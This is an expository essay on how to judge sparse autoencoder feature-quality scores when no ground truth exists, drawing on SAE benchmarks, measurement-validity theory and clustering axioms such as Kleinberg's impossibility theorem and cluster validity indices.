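# Can Measures of Feature Quality Be Validated Without Ground Truth?

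## What is scored, and what would make a score valid

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It produces a dictionary, which is a list of thousands or millions of directions. Adding a few of these directions together in the right amounts roughly reconstructs the larger network's internal state on a given input. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as French text or the profession of dentist. Different SAE designs yield different dictionaries for the same model, and researchers choose between them by comparing scores. But nobody has a list of the model's real features to check those scores against. Statisticians have argued for decades over a similar problem, which arises when they sort data into groups without knowing the right grouping.

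### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Many of the neurons that produce these numbers respond to several unrelated things, so we can't interpret an activation simply by assuming that each number tracks one thing.

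One explanation is that the network has more features to store than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in activation space that the network itself uses. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because one active feature makes its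 neighbours look slightly active too, but interference stays low as long as features rarely fire together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, despite the popularity of SAEs. The survey notes that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough dimensions to represent each one separately, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. So finding interpretable directions doesn't confirm the superposition hypothesis that motivated the search for them.

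An SAE takes the picture as its starting assumption: an activation *x* is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions. The encoder turns *x* into one number for each of the SAE's latents, of which there are usually several times as many as *x* has entries:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either fires with some strength or stays silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

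$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. A latent therefore has two halves, an encoder rule for when it fires and a decoder direction for what it contributes, and one half can be good while the other is bad. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

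where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active latents, with λ setting the exchange rate. A penalty on the *number* of active latents would be more natural, but Barez and colleagues point out that its slope is zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient-based training nothing to follow. Designers also hold each decoder column at length one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of *z*, lengthen the columns to match, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

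Newer designs mostly change the sparsity rule. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size to capture general and specific features together. None of these training objectives contains a term for what a latent means.

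### The scores

The cheapest scores need no labels. L0 is the average number of latents active per input, so lower means sparser. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average every time gets 0. A related score, loss recovered, puts the reconstruction back into the running model and compares its next-token predictions with the originals: 1 means no damage, and 0 means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros.

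The autointerp score is also unsupervised, although it involves language. A language model describes what the passages on which a latent fires have in common. A language model then gets only that description and new passages, and predicts which passages make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Task scores start from concepts that somebody has labelled. The standard collection comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, who ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The ones that matter here are these:

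- Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French, and picks the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. It trains a simple classifier (a "probe") on those latents alone and reports its accuracy on held-out text. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets.
- The sae-probes variant does the same on 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.
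- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on lopsided data, for example biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. It then switches off the *N* latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier does on balanced data, as a fraction of the gap to a classifier that never saw the bias.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class, say per profession, and switches off the *N* latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the accuracy that this classifier loses minus the average loss among the others.
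- RAVEL copies selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while it goes on naming French as the language spoken there. A cause score measures whether the intended change happened, an isolation score whether everything else stayed put, and the disentanglement score is their average.

SAEBench also tests for feature absorption, a fault in which a narrow latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short" because a latent for the word "short" already encodes that it starts with S.

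### Three meanings of "ground truth"

The ground truth for a dictionary usually means the set of directions the network uses and the moments at which each is active. In their survey, Barez and colleagues model this as a generating process, $x = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, where $D^*$ is the true dictionary, $z^*$ the true coefficients and $\epsilon$ noise. An SAE succeeds if it recovers both $D^*$ and $z^*$, up to the order and scale of the entries. Identifiability is the question of whether the data and assumptions single out one such dictionary. Classical guarantees require the true directions to be nearly at right angles to one another, a condition that Barez and colleagues think language models probably break. They also leave open whether explanations of a network's internals have an objective ground truth.

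Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes, and attributes this variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions. The first, any function of the input, was too broad because it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property people understand, was too narrow. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

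"Ground truth" can also mean the concepts that people recognise, which is practical because datasets of labelled concepts exist. But these concepts do not always match the network's own directions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding model that might rely on a chemical structure no chemist has yet described. A concept that has a name may also not be a single unit inside the model. For example, "the letter L" could be two features, one for the capital and one for the lower case. Labels are also scarce, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that their labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

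A dictionary may also count as right if it serves a purpose. Karvonen and colleagues lean this way when they argue for judging SAEs by properties that practitioners care about. If the aim is to remove gender from a classifier of professions, anyone can observe the classifier's behaviour afterwards to see whether it worked. But quality then depends on what the user wants, which is one reason Karvonen and colleagues refuse to merge their metrics into a single number. Practical success also doesn't establish the literal claim. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model may be involved in refusal too.

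Different meanings of feature quality are easy to confuse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the most thorough audit of these scores, opens with the unknown "true features" of a language model, and a page later defines SAE quality as the alignment of latents with semantically meaningful features. The two kinds of features are the same only if the model's features are meaningful to people.

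### Reliability, validity and ranking

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, and their vocabulary for this transfers well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade text. Random error, which makes repeated measurements differ, is a problem of reliability. Systematic error, which makes a score consistently measure something other than its target, is a problem of validity. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human–AI systems, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the letters in an SAE's file name gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure feature quality.

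Validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, more than of the score itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, takes this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A high autointerp score may well support the claim that short descriptions predict when these latents fire, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the latents are the model's own features. Whether autointerp is valid therefore depends on which claim the score is used to support.

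Messick's two main threats to validity both apply here. A test can leave out part of what it should cover, as when a handful of probing datasets leaves most of a dictionary untested. Its results can also depend on something irrelevant, such as the settings of the classifier it uses.

Researchers usually validate a new measure by showing that it agrees with an established one. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this proves little when the established measure is doubtful. Their example is human judgement of text, which researchers collect inconsistently. The problem is worse for dictionaries. No score has yet been shown to be reliable enough to serve as a reference, so two scores that agree may simply share a bias.

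How valid a score must be depends on what it is used for. To rank two dictionaries, it only has to put them in the right order. To certify one dictionary, say as good enough for an auditor searching a model for signs of deception, it needs a scale with a known floor and a defensible pass mark. Karvonen and colleagues designed their metrics to rank SAEs trained on the same model. In one of the controls in Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights and a matched L0 scored 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the trained SAE. The order is correct, but someone who saw only the 0.74 could easily mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful dictionary. Conversely, a test that every decent dictionary passes might be adequate for certification but useless for choosing between dictionaries.

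### Five properties of a good score

Chanin's audit, which ended by advising against TPP and SCR altogether, starts from five properties that a good score should have:

1. It tracks ground truth: where the true quality of an SAE is known, better SAEs score higher.
2. It rises as training goes on.
3. It repeats: the same SAE on the same data gets the same score, whatever the random seed.
4. It discriminates: the gaps between SAEs are much larger than the score's own jitter from one training checkpoint to the next.
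5. It is internally consistent: the ranking of SAEs survives a change in settings that ought to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents that SCR switches off.

Only the first property requires ground truth. Chanin checks it on artificial activations built from feature directions that the experimenter chose and therefore knows. This check can't be used on autointerp, which needs features with a meaning in ordinary language, or on RAVEL, which needs a real language model to intervene on.

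The other four need only a real model and some computing time. Anyone can rerun a score with new seeds, save copies of an SAE during training, or vary a setting and see whether the winner changes. These checks can rule a score out. If the winner is different on every run, the score is useless for ranking, whatever it measures. But passing the checks is weak evidence of validity, because, as Chanin says, an arbitrary function of the latents would also pass the tests for noise and discrimination if it were repeatable. Reconstruction error separates SAEs more cleanly than any of the task scores in the audit, even though people built the task scores because they doubted reconstruction error.

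Requiring scores to rise with training takes no labels, but it assumes that training improves the dictionary. That assumption is hard to dispute for a comparison between random weights and a finished SAE, but it is less secure over a shorter stretch of training. Training rewards sparsity, and sparsity encourages feature absorption, so a score that measured how reliably general latents fire might fall late in training because the latents had actually got worse.

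### The parallel with clustering

Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups without being told what the groups are, a problem similar to this one. A partition, or division of the data into groups, corresponds to a dictionary. An internal validity index grades a partition from the data alone, for instance by how tight the groups are and how far apart they lie, so it corresponds to an unsupervised score such as explained variance. Class labels, like the species of each flower in a table of petal measurements, correspond to labelled concepts and have the same weakness, since they may mark divisions that aren't in the measurements or miss some that are. The analogy is imperfect because each data point in a partition belongs to exactly one group, while an activation draws on many latents in different amounts. Researchers can also change a network's activations and observe the effect on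 its output, which a table of petal measurements doesn't allow. Still, the comparison is useful because clustering theorists have stated desirable properties as axioms and proved which ones can hold together.

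## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem and the move to quality measures

The best-known of these proofs is in Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), which lists three properties that most people would expect of any clustering method and proves that no method has all three. Kleinberg modeled the result on Arrow's theorem in economics, which shows that no way of combining individual preferences into a group choice meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Six years later, Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied that the properties no longer conflict if they are required of scores for partitions instead of the methods that produce the partitions. Researchers who compare dictionaries rely on scores, so the reply matters to them at least as much as the theorem does.

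### Three reasonable properties

A clustering function takes *n* points, with a distance between every pair, and returns a partition of the points. The points have no coordinates, so the function has only the distances to go on. Distances must be symmetric, and positive between different points. They don't have to obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route), though the theorem still holds if they do. Write *d* for the whole table of distances and *f*(*d*) for the partition that the function returns. Kleinberg's properties are these:

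- **Scale-invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves *f*(*d*) unchanged. Switching from inches to centimetres shouldn't create or destroy clusters.
- **Richness.** For every partition of the points, some table of distances makes *f* return it.
- **Consistency.** Suppose *f* returns a partition Γ. Shrink any distances you like between points in the same cluster of Γ, and stretch any you like between points in different clusters. Then *f* must still return Γ.

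Richness excludes functions that ignore the data, such as one that always puts everything in a single cluster. Consistency looks just as harmless, because if the data already supported a partition and every change strengthens the case for it, the answer ought to stay the same.

### The proof

With only two points, there is one distance and two possible partitions, together or apart. Any positive distance is a multiple of any other, so a scale-invariant function must return the same partition at every distance. It can never return the other partition, so richness fails.

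The argument for three points also uses consistency. By richness, some distances make *f* return {1,2},{3}. Suppose it does so when points 1 and 2 are 1 apart and point 3 is 2 away from each of them. Richness also means that some distances make *f* put each point in its own cluster. Suppose it does so when every distance is 10. Every pair of points is then in different clusters, so by consistency, increasing any of the distances leaves the partition unchanged. *f* must therefore return three singletons whenever every distance is at least 10.

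Multiplying the first set of distances by 10 gives 10, 20 and 20. By scale-invariance, *f* must still return {1,2},{3}. But every distance is now at least 10, so *f* must also return three singletons, which is a contradiction.

The same argument works for other distances and any number of points. If *f* returns all singletons for a data set whose largest distance is *b*, then it returns all singletons whenever every distance is at least *b*. Scaling up any data set enough makes all its distances at least *b*, so by scale-invariance *f* returns all singletons for every data set, and richness fails.

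This argument only stretches distances, and a mirror-image argument, starting from data that *f* puts into one cluster, only shrinks them. So keeping just half of the consistency axiom doesn't avoid the impossibility. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) reports the same finding for outer-consistency, where only distances between clusters change, and inner-consistency, where only distances within clusters change.

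### Only one level of detail

Giving up the two extreme partitions, all singletons and one big cluster, is not enough to rescue the three properties. One partition refines another if you can get it by splitting the other's clusters. Kleinberg proved that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return two different partitions, on any two data sets, where one refines the other. Mathematicians call a collection with no such pair an antichain.

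Six points are enough to see why. Suppose *f* can return both the fine partition {1,2},{3,4},{5,6} and the coarse partition {1,2,3,4},{5,6}. Consistency gives each partition a pair of thresholds: *f* returns the partition whenever all distances within its clusters are small enough and all distances between them are large enough. Say that for both partitions "small enough" means at most 1 and "large enough" means at least 2. Then set the distances as follows:

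- 0.1 within each of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6};
- 1 between the pairs {1,2} and {3,4};
- 2 from {5,6} to everything else.

These distances meet the thresholds for the coarse partition, so *f* returns it. If they are all doubled, to 0.2, 2 and 4, they meet the thresholds for the fine partition, so *f* returns that instead, which violates scale-invariance. Other thresholds would need a different multiplier, but a suitable set of distances always exists because the distances within pairs can be arbitrarily small.

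The converse is also true. For any antichain, *f* can choose the partition in it with the smallest total of within-cluster distances. Rescaling multiplies every total by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. A consistent change lowers the chosen partition's total by the full amount of the shrinkage and lowers any other partition's total by no more than that, so the choice again stays the same.

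The partitions into exactly *k* clusters form an antichain, because splitting a cluster always increases the number of clusters. Fixing *k* in advance therefore avoids the contradiction. The theorem applies to methods that must determine how finely to divide the data.

Kleinberg also showed that ordinary methods can have any two of the properties. Single linkage starts with each point in its own cluster and links points in order of distance, closest first, merging clusters as it goes. What it delivers depends on when it stops:

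| Single linkage stops when | It has | It lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *k* clusters remain | scale-invariance, consistency | richness |
| the next link is longer than a fixed distance *r* | richness, consistency | scale-invariance |
| the next link is longer than a fraction α of the largest distance in the data | scale-invariance, richness | consistency |

Three points are enough to show the failure of consistency in the last row. If they are all 10 apart and α is one half, the cut-off is 5 and nothing merges. If point 3 is then moved until it is 30 from the other two, the cut-off rises to 15 and points 1 and 2 merge, even though the only change was to widen gaps between existing clusters.

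Some popular methods lack consistency even with *k* fixed. The *k*-means method chooses *k* centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, and Kleinberg proved that it is inconsistent for every *k* from 2 upwards. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, show that good separation between clusters doesn't prevent this. Their example has three clusters of six points each. Two are tight and lie a distance *x* apart, where *x* can be as large as you like. The third is looser and further away, and its points lie 2*x* from its central point and 4*x* from one another. Moving a centre from one tight cluster to the loose one would reduce the total by only (2*x*)² = 4*x*², for the single point it lands on, and add about 6*x*², because six points would then depend on the neighbouring centre. So *k*-means keeps the three clusters.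 Consistency permits squeezing the loose cluster into two groups of three points, with 2*x* between the groups. A second centre there would then reduce the total by 12*x*², for three points instead of one, so *k*-means splits the loose cluster and merges the two tight ones.

### From functions to scores

This is reasonable behaviour for *k*-means, since squeezing a cluster into two tight groups is real evidence that there are two clusters. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) makes the more general objection that consistency lets anyone emphasise the structure inside a cluster without limit, but doesn't let the method change its partition in response. The permitted changes can also make a coarser partition more natural. Ackerman and Ben-David start with a good partition into six clusters, then apply changes that consistency permits until the points fall more naturally into three.

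Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that Kleinberg's consistency axiom requires more than the intuition behind it. Intuitively, shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them should not reduce confidence in the original partition. The axiom also requires that no other partition become better than the original, and this extra requirement creates the contradiction.

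They therefore changed what the axioms describe. A clustering quality measure *m* takes a partition *C* of a data set *X* with distances *d*, and gives it a number. If higher numbers are better, the translated axioms are:

1. Scale invariance: $m(C, X, \lambda d) = m(C, X, d)$ for every positive λ.
2. Consistency: if *d*′ comes from *d* by shrinking distances within clusters of *C* and stretching distances between them, then $m(C, X, d') \ge m(C, X, d)$.
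3. Richness: for every non-trivial partition *C*, some distances make *C* the best-scoring partition of all. (The trivial partitions are all singletons and one big cluster.)

To prove that these can hold together, it's enough to find one measure that satisfies them. The cleanest of theirs is called weakest link. Suppose you travel from one point to another in the same cluster by hopping between points of that cluster, choosing a route whose longest hop is as short as possible. Weakest link takes the longest hop that any pair in the same cluster needs, and divides it by the smallest distance between clusters:

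$$\mathrm{WL}(C) = \frac{\max_{x \sim y}\ \min_{\text{paths } x \to y}\ (\text{longest hop})}{\min_{x \not\sim y} d(x,y)}$$

Here $x \sim y$ means that the two points share a cluster. Lower is better, so the inequality in the consistency axiom is reversed. The measure is a ratio of distances, so rescaling doesn't change it. Shrinking distances within clusters can't lengthen the hops, and stretching distances between clusters can't reduce the denominator, so the measure is consistent. For richness, any non-trivial partition scores 1/10 if we set distances to 1 within its clusters and 10 between them. Another partition that splits one of these clusters has a denominator of 1, and one that only merges clusters includes a hop of 10, so every other non-trivial partition scores at least 1.

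The six points from before show how this avoids Kleinberg's theorem. At first, the distances are 1 within the coarse clusters {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}, and 2 between them. The coarse partition scores 1/2, better than any other. If the distances within the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} then shrink to 0.1, the coarse partition still scores 1/2, because getting from 1 to 3 still takes a hop of 1. The measure is therefore still consistent. But the fine partition now has the best score, 0.1, so a function that always returned the partition with the best weakest-link score would violate Kleinberg's consistency. The theorem still holds for functions, but Ackerman and Ben-David don't ask for the property that it rules out.

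Their own proof uses a different measure, relative margin. This measure takes one point from each cluster as its centre. For every other point, it divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. The score is the lowest average over all choices of centres. A small score means that points clearly belong to one centre. But the definition as printed is flawed, because the nearest centre may belong to a different cluster. Suppose points 1 and 2 are 1 apart and point 3 is 10 from both. The sensible partition {1,2},{3} scores 0.1. So does {1,3},{2}, where point 1 has a low ratio because it is close to point 2, the centre of the wrong cluster. With three points, some such tie occurs whatever the distances are, so richness fails. The overall result still holds, since weakest link doesn't have this flaw.

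The translated axioms still allow some unreasonable measures. For example, if lower values of a good measure are better, doubling its value unless two particular points share a cluster gives a new measure that still satisfies scale invariance, consistency and richness. But the new measure treats those two points specially because of their identity. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore added a fourth axiom, isomorphism invariance, which requires two partitions to get the same score if one can be turned into the other by swapping points without changing any distance. Weakest link satisfies this axiom because its formula depends only on distances.

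### How much the axioms settle

Ideally, every reasonable quality measure would satisfy the axioms and everything else would fail at least one. Ackerman and Ben-David concede that nobody can check this, because "there exist no semantic definition of what clustering is". They instead test the axioms on examples, where sensible measures should pass and plainly unreasonable ones should fail. Kleinberg's axioms do badly by this standard, since each one rules out some natural clustering function. The four axioms for measures do better, and Ackerman and Ben-David report that the best performers in a 1981 comparison of thirty indices by the psychometrician Glen Milligan satisfy them.

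The trouble is that so many measures pass, and those that pass can contradict one another. Replace the longest hop in weakest link with the largest distance between any two points in the same cluster. The new measure satisfies all four axioms, by the same arguments as before. Now put eight points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and compare two partitions:

| Partition | Weakest link | Largest within-cluster distance ÷ smallest gap |
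|---|---|---|
| {0,…,5}, {7,8} | 1/2 = 0.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| {0,1,2}, {3,4,5}, {7,8} | 1/1 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 |

Lower values are better in both columns. Weakest link favours two clusters because it rewards unbroken chains, while the other measure favours three because it rewards compactness. The axioms don't determine which of these properties a cluster should have.

A more artificial example shows how loose the constraints are. Consider a measure that equals weakest link for partitions into seven clusters and 1,000 times weakest link for all others. The multiplier doesn't depend on the distances, so scale invariance and consistency still hold. Relabelling points doesn't change the number of clusters, so isomorphism invariance holds too. Richness also holds, if the distances between the target clusters are a million instead of 10. Yet on most real data this measure would rate a partition into seven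 clusters as the best.

The axioms barely constrain how a measure ranks two partitions of the same data set. Scale invariance and consistency only compare a partition's scores on two different data sets. Richness only requires that each partition score best on some data set, however extreme. Isomorphism invariance does compare partitions of one data set, but only requires that mirror images score equally.

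Axioms can be more informative when they concern rankings, as van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2013) found for networks in *Axioms for graph clustering quality functions*. In networks, links of varying strength replace distances. The paper distinguishes axioms about a clustering function's output, a quality measure's values, and the order in which a measure ranks partitions. For rankings, scale invariance requires only that the better of two partitions stay better after rescaling, which is enough for choosing between them.

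Their paper also describes a useless score that satisfies network versions of all four axioms. The score is 1 if a partition's clusters are exactly the connected components of the network (the pieces with no links between them), and 0 otherwise. Most real networks consist of one giant component and some small ones, so the score is uninformative for them. Van Laarhoven and Marchiori exclude it with a continuity axiom, under which a tiny change in the links may cause only a tiny change in the score. They also add locality, which requires that changes in one part of a network not alter the ranking of partitions in an unconnected part. Locality would rule out the preference for seven clusters. It makes sense for networks, where two parts can have no link, but a table of distances always relates every point to every other.

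With these additions, the axioms now exclude some measures that people use. Modularity, a standard score for network partitions, violates both locality and the network version of consistency. Van Laarhoven and Marchiori constructed a replacement that satisfies all six axioms, but it has two parameters that control how fine the clusters are. The axioms don't determine their values, so the user has to choose them.

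One drawback of the move to measures, as Kłopotek (2023) points out in *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms*, is that it places no requirement on the clustering function. If Kleinberg's consistency held, researchers could easily make new test data by taking a data set with known clusters, shrinking the distances within clusters, stretching the distances between them, and keeping the labels. Consistency for measures doesn't justify keeping the labels, because a different partition may be the best one after the distances change. Cohen-Addad and colleagues object on similar grounds. Someone who uses a score to find the natural clustering wants the best-scoring clustering to stay the best when the evidence for it gets stronger.

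### Measures that always want more clusters, or fewer

Ackerman and Ben-David end by warning about a common shortcut, using the quantity that an algorithm minimises as a measure of quality. For example, the *k*-means loss is the total squared distance from points to the centres of their clusters, so it depends on the units and isn't scale-invariant. Normalising it, by dividing the loss of the one-cluster partition by the loss of the partition in question, makes it scale-invariant and means that higher values are better.

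Another defect of the normalised score is that it can improve when a natural group is split. For four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, a single cluster has a loss of 101. The obvious partition {0,1},{10,11} has a loss of 1 and so scores 101. Splitting one of the pairs, to get {0,1},{10},{11}, halves the loss and doubles the score to 202. The score improves because the split brings points closer to their centres, even though a person would not call the extra cluster a group.

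Ackerman and Ben-David call such a measure refinement-preferring, meaning that whenever a partition has a non-trivial refinement, some such refinement scores higher. Coarsening-preferring measures have the opposite bias. Neither kind can be rich, because some partitions always score below another and so can never come first. The bias does no harm if every candidate has the same number of clusters, but it makes comparisons across different numbers of clusters meaningless. Explained variance ranks partitions in the same order as the normalised *k*-means loss, so it has the same bias.

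Ackerman and Ben-David distinguish measures that satisfy richness from measures that prefer refinement or coarsening, and they recommend the rich ones when the right number of clusters is unknown, as it usually is. This advice is sound but limited. The seven-cluster measure is also rich, so richness rules out only a bias that no data could overcome.

### Other ways out

Several researchers have tried to keep axioms for clustering functions and weaken something else. The simplest change is to supply the number of clusters, *k*, as an input. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2012) does this and weakens richness to require only that a function be able to return every partition into *k* clusters. Scale-invariance and consistency are compatible with this weaker richness, as the antichain result suggests. Single linkage has all three properties, and so does the method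 that minimises total within-cluster distance.

Zadeh and Ben-David then add two properties. The first, order-consistency, requires the partition to depend only on the ranking of the distances, not their sizes. The second concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. If two data sets have the same tree, the function must return the same partition for both, even if their other distances differ. Single linkage is the only function that has both of these properties along with consistency and the weaker richness. The tree property suits data such as folklore manuscripts that scribes copied repeatedly, where a chain of small differences is a sign of common ancestry, but Zadeh and Ben-David don't present it as something every method should have. The theorem therefore identifies the right method for people who already know what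 kind of cluster they want.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues let the number of clusters vary and weaken consistency instead. Their functions use a loss, such as the *k*-means loss, and choose the number of clusters by a version of the "elbow" rule. The rule picks the *k* with the largest ratio $\mathrm{OPT}_{k-1}/\mathrm{OPT}_k$, where $\mathrm{OPT}_k$ is the lowest loss of any partition into *k* clusters. For the points 0, 1, 10 and 11, going from one cluster to two divides the *k*-means loss by 101 and going from two to three divides it by only 2, so the rule picks two. Refined consistency requires the partition to stay the same under squeezing and stretching only if the chosen number of clusters does not change.

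Single linkage satisfies this weaker axiom along with scale-invariance and richness. In the worst case *k*-means still fails, but it succeeds if each point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own, and no cluster is more than one and a half times the size of another. Kłopotek reaches a similar result with a different condition. If every distance between clusters exceeds $\sqrt{2Q}$, where *Q* is the partition's *k*-means loss, then the partition is the best one for that number of clusters and remains the best after any consistent change. These results are reassuring for data with obvious clusters, but they offer little for data where people would disagree about the clusters, which is where a criterion would be most useful.

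Kłopotek describes a relaxation that Kleinberg also tried, which allows the new partition to be a refinement of the old one after a consistent change. The contradiction persists, but it disappears if the function is not required to be able to return the all-singletons partition. This exception makes sense given the short proof above. The all-singletons partition is the only one that cannot be refined further, so the relaxed axiom is as strict as the original for it.

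The most recent attempt, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026), considers methods that return a tree of nested clusters instead of a single partition. For the six points, one tree can contain {1,2,3,4} and, inside it, {1,2} and {3,4}, so when the pairs tighten, the method can report them without giving up the larger cluster. Consistency now requires only that a partition present in the tree remain present after the data change in its favour. Kuroda and colleagues add the requirement that labels not matter and prove that uncountably many methods satisfy all the axioms. These include a version of single linkage that merges ties simultaneously, but not the corresponding versions of the other classical linkage methods.

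Any finite set of these methods will agree about clusters that are far enough apart, because each method has thresholds for separation. Its tree includes every cluster whose ratio of largest internal distance to smallest distance to an outside point is below the threshold for clusters of that size. But the thresholds vary between methods and can be arbitrarily close to zero. For any data set and any cluster in it, other than single points and the whole set, some method that satisfies the axioms leaves that cluster out. Many practical tasks also need a single partition, which requires cutting the tree. A rule for cutting the tree turns the method back into a clustering function, which by Kleinberg's theorem cannot have all three of the original properties.

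## The dispute over cluster validity indices

Many quality measures satisfy the axioms, so anyone with real data still has to choose one. Statisticians call these measures cluster validity indices. They have compared the indices for more than forty years, and which one performs best still depends on the test.

### Internal and external indices

Most internal indices, which need only the data and the partition, combine the compactness of the clusters with their separation. A popular one is the silhouette. For each point *i*, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point then scores

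$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A point's silhouette score is close to 1 when the point is much nearer, on average, to its own cluster than to any other, and negative when another cluster is nearer. The silhouette of a partition is the mean score over all points.

Three other indices appear in most comparisons:

- Caliński–Harabasz divides the spread of the cluster centres by the spread of the points around those centres, with a correction for the number of clusters. If that number is fixed, it ranks partitions exactly as the *k*-means loss does.
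- Dunn is the compactness measure that conflicted with weakest link over eight points on a line, turned upside down so that higher is better.
- Davies–Bouldin adds the spreads of two clusters and divides by the distance between their centres. It does this for each cluster and its worst-separated neighbour, then averages the results.

Those eight points, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, also show how indices can conflict when both candidates have two clusters:

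| Index | Better if | {0,…,5}, {7,8} | {0,1,2,3}, {4,5,7,8} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | lower | 0.5 | 2 |
| Silhouette | higher | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Dunn | higher | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Davies–Bouldin | lower | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| *k*-means loss | lower | 18 | 15 |
| Caliński–Harabasz | higher | 12.5 | 16.2 |

The first four rows favour cutting at the widest gap, between 5 and 7. The last two favour a cut between 3 and 4, which are only 1 apart. Because the *k*-means loss squares distances, the long cluster {0,…,5} contributes 17.5 of the total loss of 18 when the cut is at the widest gap. Splitting that cluster reduces the loss by more than grouping 4 and 5 with 7 and 8 adds. (The lowest loss of any two-way split is 14.7, for {0,…,4},{5,7,8}, which also breaks the evenly spaced chain.) Fixing the number of clusters avoids Kleinberg's theorem, but the indices still disagree.

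An external index compares a partition with a supplied reference partition. Many external indices count pairs of points. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two partitions agree, either by putting both points in the same cluster or by separating them. The Jaccard index leaves out the pairs that both partitions separate. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) rescales the Rand index so that a perfect match scores 1 and a random partition scores 0 on average.

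### Tests with planted clusters

Researchers usually test an internal index by computing it on data whose grouping they already know and checking whether it indicates that grouping. Glen Milligan and Martha Cooper established this approach in 1985. They generated artificial data with two to five clusters that didn't overlap, ran four hierarchical clustering methods, and counted how often each of 30 indices indicated the right number of clusters. Some of the indices did badly even though the task was easy, since the clustering methods recovered the known clusters very well. The manual for the statistics package Stata still cites the study for identifying Caliński–Harabasz as one of the two best indices.

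Failure on data this easy counts strongly against an index, but success is weaker evidence in its favour, and checking only the number of clusters is a crude test. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, show a data set with four planted clusters on which *k*-means gives a better partition with three clusters than with four. An index that chose the better partition would be marked wrong. Some later studies avoid this problem by using an external index to decide which candidate partition is best, but they still penalise an index as heavily for choosing the second-best candidate as for choosing a meaningless one.

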